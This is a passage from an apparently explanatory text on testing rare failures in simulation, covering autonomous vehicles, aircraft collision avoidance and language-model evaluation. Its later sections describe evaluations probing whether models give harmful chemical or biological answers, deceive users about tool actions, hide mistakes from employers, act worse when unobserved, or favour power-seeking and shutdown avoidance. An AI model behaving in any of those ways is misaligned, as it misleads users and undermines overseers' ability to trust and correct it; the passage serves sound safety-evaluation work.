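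The bonus has to be large enough that collisions score higher than near misses. If the pedestrian keeps walking for all six steps and the car misses them by 0.5 m, the reward is 6 ln(0.9) − 0.5, or about −1.1. Without a bonus, either collision would score lower than this near miss, but a bonus of 100 puts both far above it.

To choose the moves, Lee and colleagues used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a record of the moves it has tried and what followed. At each step it usually picks the move with the highest value of

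Q + c √(ln N / n)

where Q is the average total reward after that move, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has reached that point in the game, and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves that the search has seldom tried, so it doesn't commit itself too early to one that happened to do well.

The researchers applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They had only the compiled program and couldn't read or set its internal state. The search therefore chose *seeds*, the numbers that start a random number generator. The same sequence of seeds always reproduced the same flight, so the search could return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led to it.

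Most of the disturbances were the manoeuvres that pilots made when they weren't following instructions. In 100 two-aircraft searches of 2,000 sequences each, the method found a near mid-air collision in 18. With three aircraft, 25 of 100 searches found one. Random sampling with the same computing time found none in two-aircraft encounters.

These percentages aren't failure rates, because the aircraft started in positions likely to lead to a near collision and the search then selected the most damaging manoeuvres. Many of the failures were also very unlikely. In some, a pilot manoeuvred aggressively against the instruction during the five seconds before complying.

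A more useful discovery was that ACAS X could fail when three aircraft met. It coordinated aircraft in pairs, so each could receive conflicting messages from the other two. All three then got the same instruction and gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X alongside TCAS, the older system it replaces, and looked for encounters in which only one of them failed. They saved the ten best sequences from each of 2,700 starting positions. In 28 of these 27,000 sequences, ACAS X failed and TCAS didn't. A second search, with the roles reversed, found 39 in which only TCAS failed. The comparison agrees with other evidence that ACAS X is safer. It also gave the developers specific cases in which ACAS X did worse, often because it warned pilots later.

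### When a rerun changes the verdict

Many driving simulators don't reproduce a run exactly even when testers repeat every setting. Programmers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails without any change to the software. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how common this is. They generated random tests for five combinations of simulator and driving system and ran each test ten times. They judged the first four combinations by four rules, such as staying in lane and keeping a safe distance from other cars, and the last by lane-keeping alone:

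| Simulator and driving system | Number of tests | Tests with mixed verdicts, for the worst rule |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in controller | 1,000 | 16% |
| CARLA, Pylot (several neural networks) | 1,000 | 6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (one neural network) | 100 | 40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 1,000 | 74% |
| BeamNG, lane-keeping task from a 2023 tool competition | 1,000 | 1% |

The competition task used a single-lane road with no other vehicles, so its low figure may not apply to busier scenes. In *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) found that about a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026).

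A search that runs each configuration once can easily miss a failure of this kind. Amini and colleagues compared two random searches of 1,000 tests each. One ran every test once, and the other ran every test ten times and kept the worst result. For Pylot's lane-keeping, the first found no failures and the second found 12. If 12 tests each fail one time in ten, single runs will miss all of them 28% of the time (0.9^12). But the second search used ten times as many simulations, so a fairer comparison would have let the first search try 10,000 different tests.

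Some researchers discard flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports discarding between 1% and 5% of its tests for this reason. Evidence from Amini and colleagues suggests that this is a mistake. They watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found only one in which the variation was physically impossible, because the streets vanished from under the car. In 28 others, every run looked like normal driving, though the car might hit another vehicle in one run and narrowly avoid it in the next. The remaining 11 showed erratic behaviour, such as a car spinning round, which the controller might have caused.

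Rerunning every test ten times takes a lot of computing time, so the researchers trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test was flaky. The classifiers' F1 scores were between 0.82 and 0.96 in the three combinations they tried. Testers could use such a classifier to reserve most of their reruns for the doubtful tests, though it would need training data for each new system.

### What an unsuccessful search shows

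A developer who searches for a month and finds no failures can't safely conclude that there are few to find. When one of Lee and colleagues' searches found no near mid-air collision, they couldn't tell whether none was possible from that starting position or the search had missed one.

The conclusion a developer can draw from a search that finds nothing depends first on how often the search would find a failure if there were one. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the car has a serious fault. If the search would find such a fault 90% of the time, finding nothing reduces that chance to 0.05 / 0.55, or 9%. If it would find one only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 0.45 / 0.95, or 47%.

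Developers can estimate this detection rate by planting known faults and counting how many the search finds, but the estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones. A search might find 19 of 20 planted braking faults, because each one reduces the margin over a wide range of speeds, and still have little chance of finding the flare. The Department of Defense guidebook lists AI models' sensitivity to small changes in input among the obstacles to testing them. This sensitivity also makes it harder to plant a representative set of faults.

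The search must also cover every condition that matters. If the testers never vary the sun's height, searching over speed and distance will not reveal lens flare. The simulator must be accurate in the cases the search tests, too. Because a search looks for extreme results, it tends to find errors in the simulator as well as faults in the car. It can use all its simulation runs on false failures, as Borg and colleagues' two disagreeing simulators suggest. If the simulator omits an effect such as lens flare, the search cannot find the failures that effect causes.

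A search that finds no failures doesn't establish a failure rate. The rule that the rate is below 3/N after N passes, with 95% confidence, applies only to tests drawn at random from the operational profile. Suppose a developer makes 10,000 runs without a failure, but the search chose 9,000 of them and only 1,000 were random. The rule gives an upper limit of 0.3%, based on the 1,000 random runs, not 0.03%. Estimating failure probabilities from deliberately chosen tests requires methods that correct for how the tests were chosen.

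### Searching in order to repair

People who build these tools can reply that they mean them to find faults for engineers to fix, not to prove a system safe when a search finds no failures. For this purpose, a search only has to find more useful failures than the alternatives would with the same amount of simulation. The results for ACAS X meet this standard. Lee and colleagues gave their findings to the development team while the system was still changing, and random sampling would have found no failures for the team to examine.

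To fix a failure, engineers need to understand it as well as find it. *Delta debugging* helps by cutting a failing test down to the parts that cause the failure. The program removes part of the test and runs the rest. If the test still fails, the program leaves that part out and tries removing another, until removing any single element would make the failure disappear. A ten-minute drive that ends in a collision might shrink to a few seconds with one pedestrian and a low sun.

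With a flaky simulator, engineers can't tell from one run whether the removed part of a test mattered. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, therefore repeat the runs and compare the results statistically. They tried this on software that assigns lifts to passengers and on a small mobile robot. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, probably because they left out events that added random variation. Some flaky failures become repeatable once engineers isolate the cause, which is another reason not to discard them.

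The repair argument justifies searching, but it doesn't help a manufacturer who later cites a search that found no failures in a safety case. The value of a repair also depends on whether engineers fix the cause or only the example. If a search finds the collision at 12.5° and the engineers fit a lens hood that blocks the flare, they also remove the failures at 12.35° and 12.65° that nobody has seen. If they only retrain the tracker on pictures taken at 12.5°, it may still lose the pedestrian at 12.35°, even though a repeat of the original test will pass.

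## Estimating how often a system will fail

A search may show that the braking car hits the pedestrian when the sun is at 12.5°, but it does not show whether this will happen once a week or once a decade. The share of runs that end in a collision does not measure this either, because the search can return to the flare band thousands of times even if real cars rarely meet a pedestrian at that sun height.

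Another reason to measure frequency, given in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), is that nobody can fully define correct driving. A car may be right to run a red light, for example, if an out-of-control truck is about to hit it from behind. The paper therefore estimates how often a measure of safety, such as the shortest time to collision during a run, falls below a threshold in ordinary traffic.

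The simplest way to find out is to draw configurations at random from the operational profile and count the failures. If the probability of failure is v, an estimate that is accurate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, takes about

(1.645 / 0.3)² / v ≈ 30 / v

runs. For a failure that happens once in ten million runs, that is 300 million runs, and nearly all of them are uneventful.

### Importance sampling

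*Importance sampling* makes failures more common in the tests and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the probability of configuration x in real use, and let F(x) be 1 if the system fails there and 0 if it passes. The failure probability is

v = Σ p(x) F(x)

Now choose another distribution, q, that favours failures. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

v = Σ q(x) × F(x) × p(x) / q(x)

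The right-hand side is an average over configurations drawn from q. Testers can therefore estimate it by drawing N configurations from q, adding up p(x)/q(x) for those that fail, and dividing the total by N. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the failure's *weight*. If a configuration comes up 50 times as often in the tests as in real use, each failure it produces counts as one-fiftieth of a failure.

Suppose a search has found the collision at 12.5°, and every sun height from 0° to 90° is equally likely in real use. The testers draw half their heights from the whole range and half from between 12° and 13°. Heights between 12° and 13° then come up 45.5 times as often as in real use, so each failure is given a weight of 1/45.5, or 0.022. In 1,000 runs, about 202 fail, and the estimated failure rate is 202 × 0.022 / 1,000, or 0.44%, which matches the true rate. The standard error is about 6% of the estimate.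 If all 1,000 heights were drawn at random from the whole range, the standard error would be 47%, and the testers would need about 57,000 runs to reduce it to 6%.

The ideal q would draw only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities. Every weight would then equal v, so a single run would give the exact answer. But to build that q, testers would already need to know every failure and its probability. In practice they guess q, and the guess must give some probability to every configuration that can fail, or the estimate will leave some failures out.

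Importance sampling also becomes less accurate in long runs, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios at each random step. Suppose another driver has a 1% chance of making a risky move each tenth of a second, and the testers raise this to 2%. The average squared weight, which governs the error, grows by about 0.5% a step, reaching 1.7 after ten seconds, about 160 after 100 seconds and more than 10^22 after 1,000 seconds. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, say this growth is why most importance-sampling tests of driverless cars cover only short scenes with few road users.

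### Splitting a rare event into stages

*Splitting* avoids weights by reaching a rare failure through a chain of less rare events. Suppose a car collides with a cyclist once in a million runs. The testers choose a series of shrinking gaps between the two, so that one run in ten reaches the first gap, one in ten of those reaches the next, and so on, with a collision as the sixth stage. They start 1,000 runs and save the simulator's state in the 100 or so that reach the first gap. They then restart 1,000 copies from those saved moments, with fresh random behaviour from then on, and repeat the process at each stage. The estimated probability of a collision is the product of the six fractions:

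0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

This takes 6,000 runs. If the copies were independent, the standard error would be about 23%, and it would take more than 18 million ordinary random runs to match that. The real error is larger because copies restarted from the same moment share a history.

The method works only if runs pass through stages on the way to failure. The margin gives no warning of the lens flare, so it can't be used to define those stages. Unless the tracker's score gives a warning, the testers can't tell which safe runs to copy.

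Splitting can also miss a whole type of failure. If all the runs that reach the first gap involve a cyclist swerving, every later copy will start from a swerve, and a collision that begins with the car misreading a traffic light may never appear.

### Training traffic to cause crashes

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied importance sampling to longer journeys by changing as little of the traffic as possible. The surrounding cars in its simulations normally behave like the human drivers in recordings collected by the University of Michigan. At dangerous moments, the program selects the car that most threatens the vehicle under test, and a neural network sets the probability that this car makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. All other behaviour keeps its natural probability, so most of the ratios that make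 up the weight are exactly 1.

The network is trained by reinforcement learning. It receives no reward for a safe run and a penalty for a crash, and the penalty grows with the crash's weight. Heavily weighted crashes cause most of the error, because a single one can shift the whole estimate.

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed even at the simpler task of making the test vehicle crash, because almost nothing in the training data affected whether it crashed. Feng and colleagues therefore developed *dense reinforcement learning*, which removes the moments when no move by another car would change the risk of a crash and joins up the rest. This discarded 99.3% of the time steps, and the network then learned to cause crashes.

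The researchers also found that the network must not be used to collect its own training data. If it fails to identify a hostile move that often leads to a crash, the data will never include that crash, and training can't correct the mistake. Networks trained this way gave estimates of the crash rate that were too low. The researchers instead collected the data with a fixed 1% chance of a hostile move.

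They compared how many tests each method needed for an estimate accurate to within 30%:

| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
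| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the two-lane highway, the trained traffic caused a crash in about one run in 300, compared with one in 6 million in natural traffic. Each crash in the trained traffic therefore counted, on average, as about one twenty-thousandth of a crash in natural traffic. The weighted crash rates agreed with those from 234 million runs in natural traffic, but those runs would have contained only about 37 crashes, too few for the comparison to reveal a small bias.

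The often-quoted speed-up of 100,000 times comes only from the test tracks, where a real car drove among simulated vehicles. The researchers used simpler models of human drivers there because the full models would have required around 10,000 laps. A figure of about 1,000 or 2,000 better indicates how much the method speeds up testing.

The track figures also show that such an estimate covers only the kinds of crash the tests are designed to provoke. Needing 21 million natural tests implies a crash rate of about one in 700,000, which the researchers estimated from 117 tests. This is possible for crashes that hostile traffic provokes, because the network makes them far more common, but not for crashes with other causes. By the 3/N rule for random tests, 117 tests can rule out an unrelated kind of crash only if it would happen in more than about 2.6% of tests. The study varied only traffic and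 road layout, and the real car received the other vehicles' positions by radio, so a fault like lens flare could not have appeared.

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) extends this work by using dense reinforcement learning to build test environments that adapt to the vehicle. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) describes a study that selects a small set of representative test cases from a database of human driving. Such a set can represent the situations people meet, but a learned system may fail in situations that people find easy and nobody thought to record. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) points out that rare-event simulation commonly relies on simplified random models, which can make the interactions between vehicles less realistic.

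### Why rarity is a problem in itself

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) argues that driverless cars are hard to make safe because dangerous events are rare and involve many variables. Importance sampling is the usual way to handle rare events, but its weights become unmanageable when there are many variables. Deep learning can handle many variables but needs informative examples, and almost none of the data from ordinary driving is informative about crashes. Engineers often blame a "long tail" of unusual situations instead, but the paper argues that the shape of the distribution isn't what matters.

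A neural network learns by estimating, from a batch of examples, how to adjust its settings. Liu and Feng calculate how much less precise this estimate becomes when few of the examples matter. Suppose only a share ρ of the examples, the critical ones, affects the right adjustment, while the rest add noise that averages out to zero. If the noise is equally strong in both kinds of example, using all the data instead of only the critical examples makes the variance of the estimate at least 1/ρ times as large. When one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large. Liu and Feng think equal noise is a reasonable assumption early in training, when the network's settings are still random.

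Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, which sounds worse than it is because they measure rarity by the number of zeros in the probability. The variance is therefore inversely proportional to the probability. The problem still gets harder as cars become safer, because developers have fewer dangerous events to learn from. According to Liu and Feng, existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios of up to about a thousand to one, but the ratios in driving often exceed a million to one.

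One remedy they suggest is to train only on the critical data, as dense reinforcement learning does. They also suggest building models that can reason about unfamiliar situations, and preventing dangerous situations, for instance with roadside sensors that see round corners. To train only on critical data, though, developers must first decide which data are critical. Feng and colleagues used a measure of crash risk over the next second or so, which works for a car cutting in but would miss dangers it wasn't built to recognise.

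### A precise estimate that is eleven times too low

Suppose a system can fail in two ways. Failure A has a probability of 0.00001, and the testers know about it. Failure B is ten times as likely, but it lies in a small region that they haven't found. They choose a q that produces failure A in half of all runs and gives B's region a probability of 0.0000001. They then make 100,000 runs.

| | Failure A | Failure B |
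|---|---|---|
| Probability in real use | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Probability under q | 0.5 | 0.0000001 |
| Expected appearances in 100,000 runs | 50,000 | 0.01 |
| Weight of each failure | 0.00002 | 1,000 |

There is a 99% chance that B never appears, in which case the estimate is 50,000 × 0.00002 / 100,000, or 0.00001. The true failure probability is 0.00011, eleven times higher, yet the estimate's calculated standard error is only 0.3%. If the testers repeat the exercise with new random numbers, they will almost certainly get the same answer and become more confident in it.

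Importance sampling is still *unbiased* here, meaning that its estimates are right on average. In about one exercise in a hundred, B appears once. That single run adds 1,000 / 100,000, or 0.01, to the estimate, making it about 91 times too high. The other ninety-nine estimates are far too low, which brings the average to the correct figure. This doesn't help a developer who does the exercise only once, and who might discard the high result as an error.

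Plain random testing would have given a much better estimate, so a badly chosen q can be worse than none. In 100,000 runs drawn from the operational profile, the testers would expect about ten cases of B and one of A, and the estimate would have a standard error of about 30%.

A common safeguard is to draw part of the sample from real use. Yang and colleagues build this into their method with the formula

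q(x) = ε p(x) + (1 − ε) p_c(x)

where p_c is the real distribution restricted to situations that the surrogate considers risky, and ε is the share of tests drawn from the whole profile. No weight can exceed 1/ε. If the testers in the example draw half their runs this way, they should see B about five times, and there is a 99.3% chance that they will see it at least once. The standard error for A rises only from 0.3% to about 0.5%.

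Yang and colleagues' claim that the formula guarantees complete coverage of the failure states is true only if testing goes on indefinitely. With 50,000 random runs, testers would still have a 95% chance of missing a third failure whose probability is one in a million. If the random runs turn up nothing new, the testers can conclude from the 3/N rule only that the undiscovered failures have a total probability below 0.00006, which is six times the probability of A. Even if they know A's probability to within 1%, they know the system's total failure probability much less precisely.

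### Certifying an upper limit

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, showed that this danger arises with standard methods. They built an artificial problem with two inputs and two separate ways to fail. They tried the *cross-entropy* method, which starts with a less rare version of the failure and repeatedly refits q to the failures it finds. A simple version found only one of the two ways to fail, and its estimates were about 50% too low, although it usually reported a relative error below 5%. A splitting method gave estimates 30% to 40% too low.

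The paper's own method is designed to give an upper limit on the failure probability instead of the probability itself. It assumes that the failure region is *orthogonally monotone*, meaning that if a configuration fails, so does every configuration that is at least as extreme in every input. So if a configuration passes, every configuration that is no more extreme in any input passes too.

For the braking car, the inputs might be speed and brake wear. If the car stops in time at 12 m/s with brakes that are 20% worn, it should also stop in time at any lower speed with less worn brakes. On a graph of speed against wear, each passed test therefore rules out failures in the rectangle between that test's point and the corner where speed and wear are lowest. The testers treat everything outside these rectangles as a possible failure, so the area they count must contain every real failure.

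That area has a jagged, stepped edge, which makes importance sampling inefficient. Arief and colleagues therefore train a neural network to separate passes from failures, and shift its threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies within the cleared rectangles. The program then finds the most likely point in the possible failure region, sets aside the part of the region beyond it, and repeats this on what remains until nothing is left. The points it finds are called *dominating points*. A q that concentrates tests around each of them can't leave out an important part of the region.

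A poorly trained network makes the limit higher than necessary, but the limit is still valid. This is an advantage over the other methods, whose mistakes can make a system look safer than it is.

The researchers also tested a car following a human driver who chose 15 random accelerations over a minute. Ordinary random sampling produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. They estimate that their method could take about 400 seconds to check whether the crash rate is below one in 100 million, compared with 3.7 months for random sampling. But the following car used a standard formula for keeping its distance, not a learned driving system, and the researchers describe this case as only close to monotone.

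The lens flare breaks this assumption. If a higher sun counts as more extreme, a pass at 13° clears every lower height, and if a lower sun counts as more extreme, a pass at 12° clears every greater height. Either way, the method would certify the collision at 12.5° as safe. The assumption also fails for TFv6, the driving system that stopped for clutter at the roadside but drove past objects sticking far into the lane. The method also assumes that the inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution, or at least one in which extreme values are very rare. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no guarantee when the failure region isn't monotone. Anyone using the certificate therefore has to show that danger only ever increases in one direction, instead of showing that q covers every failure.

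### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

A developer may test a language model on a thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to predict failures at that scale from a small test in which none occurred.

A model's answers vary by chance, so a query that it refuses 999 times might get a harmful answer the thousandth time. The query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that a single reply shows the unwanted behaviour. Like the margin for a car, it measures how close a passed test came to failing.

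The forecast depends on how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of queries increases. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of record highs and lows, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

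The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n gives −(ln n + b) / a, the score that one query in n should exceed. The formula p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) then converts that score back into a probability.

In an invented example, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. Written as powers of ten, these are 10^−4 and 10^−3, so the exponent has shrunk by a quarter. According to the formula, it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase:

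| Number of queries | Forecast for the most dangerous query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 5.4% |

Small risks can add up across many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk.

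For their main experiments, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested two Claude models from Anthropic, where most of them worked, and the base versions of both models. To save computing time, they usually measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a program can calculate without generating any replies. They then used the results from 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

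The new method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. If both figures for the new method cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the new method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

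In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether they contained a key piece of harmful information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would get such a reply more than half the time. In another experiment, the researchers varied the standing instructions that tell a model what job to do, and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error was 5 percentage points, against 12 for the simpler method. But a model's multiple-choice answers may not predict what it does with real tools.

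None of the forecasts went beyond about a thousand times the size of the test, so any claim about their accuracy at billions of queries is itself an extrapolation. The method also assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as later ones. The researchers suggest drawing test queries from records of past use, but people trying to misuse a model change their queries when they learn what works.

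### When the tail has a second cause

The ten highest scores can reveal only the causes of failure present among them. Suppose the model in the example also gives a harmful answer 90% of the time when a query contains an unusual phrase, which appears in one query in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of not including the phrase. In that case, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and the line fits them well.

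Extrapolating the line gives an elicitation probability of 2.1% for the most dangerous of 100,000 queries. But there is a 63% chance that at least one of them contains the phrase, in which case the true probability is 90%. Among a million queries, about ten would contain the phrase and about nine of those would get harmful answers, even if the forecast for ordinary queries were exactly right.

Sampling more replies to the same 1,000 queries wouldn't help, because none of those queries contains the phrase. The testers would need about 300,000 different queries for a 95% chance of including it at least once. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test may be too small to capture how the extreme tail behaves, and that their forecasts depend heavily on which queries the test happens to include.

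The researchers suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast as queries arrive. A query that scored far above the line would reveal the second cause, but only after a user had sent it.

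## Simulated environments for language-model agents

Jones and colleagues forecast what a language model will write, but an agent can also take actions, such as cancelling an order, deleting a file or sending an email. Testers need an environment where it can do this without affecting anyone. A driving simulator computes a car's motion from equations, but no equations describe a shop's returns desk or an impatient customer, so testers either run real software or have another language model simulate the desk or the customer.

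### Real tools and imitated ones

A *sandbox* is a closed-off computer system in which an agent can run programs and change files. If the agent deletes a folder there, the folder is really gone, and every later command reflects that. Someone has to install the software, fill the sandbox with believable data and reset it after each run. Some tools, such as a bank's payment system, can't be copied into a sandbox.

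Alternatively, a second language model can imitate the tool. If the agent requests all payments over £500, for example, the second model makes up a reply based on a description of the payment system. ToolEmu, a research system from 2023, was an early example. This method lets testers try tools that nobody has installed, but the second model has no actual list of payments to draw on. It might report three payments at one step and four at the next, and if the agent then makes a mistake, the contradiction may be the only cause.

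Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI combined the two methods for coding agents in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They used about 120,000 records of work that agents had done for OpenAI staff. The imitator could consult the original record, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of earlier tool replies, and read-only versions of network services. It could also actually run some commands in the copied code.

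To check the result, a judge model compared a real ending with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. But the judge was GPT-5.4, the same model that imitated the tools, and a reply can be convincing without being correct. For example, the imitator might output a normal result for a program that would have crashed if it had really been run.

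### One task from start to score

τ-bench (tau-bench) is a widely used test of customer-service agents, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. An invented task in the same style shows how the parts of such a test fit together.

The shop's database contains one order, paid for by card, for a £40 lamp and a £25 kettle. The agent has tools for finding a customer, viewing an order and registering a return. Its written policy is to check who the customer is, describe the return and get a clear "yes" before registering it. A second language model plays the customer, with instructions to return the lamp, keep the kettle and ask how much the refund will be.

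In a successful run, the customer asks to return a lamp, and the agent asks for her email address and finds the order. It offers to take back the lamp and refund £40 to her card. She agrees, the agent registers the return, and the conversation ends.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) describes the two checks that a program then makes. The final database must match the expected one exactly, with the lamp marked for return, the refund going to the card and the kettle unchanged. The agent's messages must also contain the required information, here "40". The run scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise.

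These checks are easy to run and repeat, but they can wrongly pass or fail an agent. An agent that registers the return before the customer says yes breaks the policy but still scores 1, because the database ends up the same. An agent that does everything right scores 0 if it writes the amount as "forty pounds". The score also does not show how close an agent came to returning the kettle.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had people play the customer in τ-bench and then asked them whether the agent had succeeded. They said the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations with an official score of 0, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those with a score of 1. The agent's official success rate with people was 63.6%. If all these figures cover the same conversations, the success rate according to the customers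 was about 68%, close to the official rate, but their verdicts differed from the official scores in about 47% of conversations. Customers can be mistaken, since they can't see the database and may be happy with a refund that went to the wrong account. Still, a score that agrees with customers on average can be a poor guide to which conversations went wrong.

### Simulated customers and real ones

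Zhou and colleagues also measured how well language models stand in for customers. They kept the agent (GPT-5.2) and the 165 tasks the same, and compared 451 people with 31 simulated customers. The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people, and its success rate reached 77.8% with the most lenient one. Its failure rate was 22% with that simulator and 36% with people, so a tester relying on it would underestimate the failure rate by about two-fifths.

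The simulated customers, played by GPT-4o, were too helpful. Very short messages made up 29% of people's messages but 1% of GPT-4o's, and people were polite in 15% of their messages, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. In the lamp task, a simulated customer might give her name, email address and order details at once, while a real one might write "need to return something". The agent then has to work out what to ask, and can make mistakes in doing so.

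Simulated customers that are harder for an agent to serve aren't necessarily more realistic. The agent succeeded less often with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or write like people than it did with real people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' failure to follow the task instructions. In a trial on 50 tasks, asking a general-purpose model to behave more like the people in the study brought some of its habits closer to theirs, but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

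Results also depend on which model plays the customer. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only that model, the success rate of a GPT-4o agent ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then chose 18 retail tasks, three for each possible number of successes in five simulated runs, from zero to five, so the average simulated success rate was 50%. When people in the United States played the customer, the average was 45.2%, so the simulation seems reasonably accurate.

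The errors were larger for some groups of tasks than on average. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%. The first gap may partly be due to chance, because the researchers chose tasks by their results in five runs, and a task with a true success rate of 30% will fail all five 17% of the time. Chance is less likely to explain the second gap. The average retail task had a simulated success rate of about 68%, so tasks that scored 60% should, if anything, have done slightly better when repeated.

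The simulation also represented some people better than others. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% of the time) than with the first (50.6%).

The participants in both studies were acting out a task, and someone who has really lost money may be less patient. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents widely with simulated customers and then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people. Provided that testers choose the repeated tasks at random, they could use the results from both versions to correct the simulated average, as Badithela and colleagues did with robots.

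### Auditors that invent the scenario

A fixed set of tasks covers only situations that its designers thought of. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that uses one language model to invent test scenarios for another. A tester writes a short *seed instruction*, such as "find out whether the model will hide a mistake from its employer". The *auditor* model then makes up a company, writes the standing instructions for the *target* (the model under test), plays the target's user and imitates its tools. It can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A *judge* model then reads the conversation and scores it for traits such as deception.

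Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran every target on 181 seed instructions with two different auditors, producing 362 conversations per target, each scored by three judges. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they aren't failure rates, because an audit is a search for failures rather than a random sample of real use. Anthropic explains that the absolute size of the scores depends on how many of the seed instructions could plausibly bring out the trait, which is largely arbitrary.

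Audits are also difficult to repeat. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that the auditor normally invents new data and user replies for each run. Suppose a tester adds a line telling the target that nobody is watching, and the target then behaves worse. The new line may be the cause, but the auditor may also have invented a ruder employer this time, and the wording of a prompt can change a model's answer. To isolate the effect of the new line, the tester has to hold the rest of the scenario fixed or repeat both versions many times.

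When an audit finds a failure, Anthropic advises asking whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model would behave the same way there. A believable scenario isn't enough to make the failure informative, because the model might still behave differently in real use.

The third version of Petri lets testers change the auditor and the target's setup separately. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people will see Petri's results as independent of any AI company. Meridian Labs has since made smaller updates, up to at least version 3.0.9.

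### Replaying real conversations

Testers can estimate how often a new model will misbehave by having it continue real conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations that ChatGPT users had held with an earlier model, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about what a tool had done. The share of replies it flagged was their forecast. After release, they ran the same checks on the new model's real conversations and compared the results with the forecast.

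Replay is random testing with the operational profile taken from records of actual use. Developers rarely publish both the forecast and the outcome. The researchers first checked whether the tests predicted if each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. For disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests made from prompts that had caused trouble in the past.

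The researchers compared replay's forecasts for GPT-5.4 with a simpler method, assuming that rates would not change from the previous model. Replay was more accurate in only 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better, so the results didn't support the researchers' hypothesis that it would outperform the simpler method. It did better among the 11 categories whose rates had changed by at least 1.5 times, with the smaller error in 8 of them. This is a reasonable case for using replay, because a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change.

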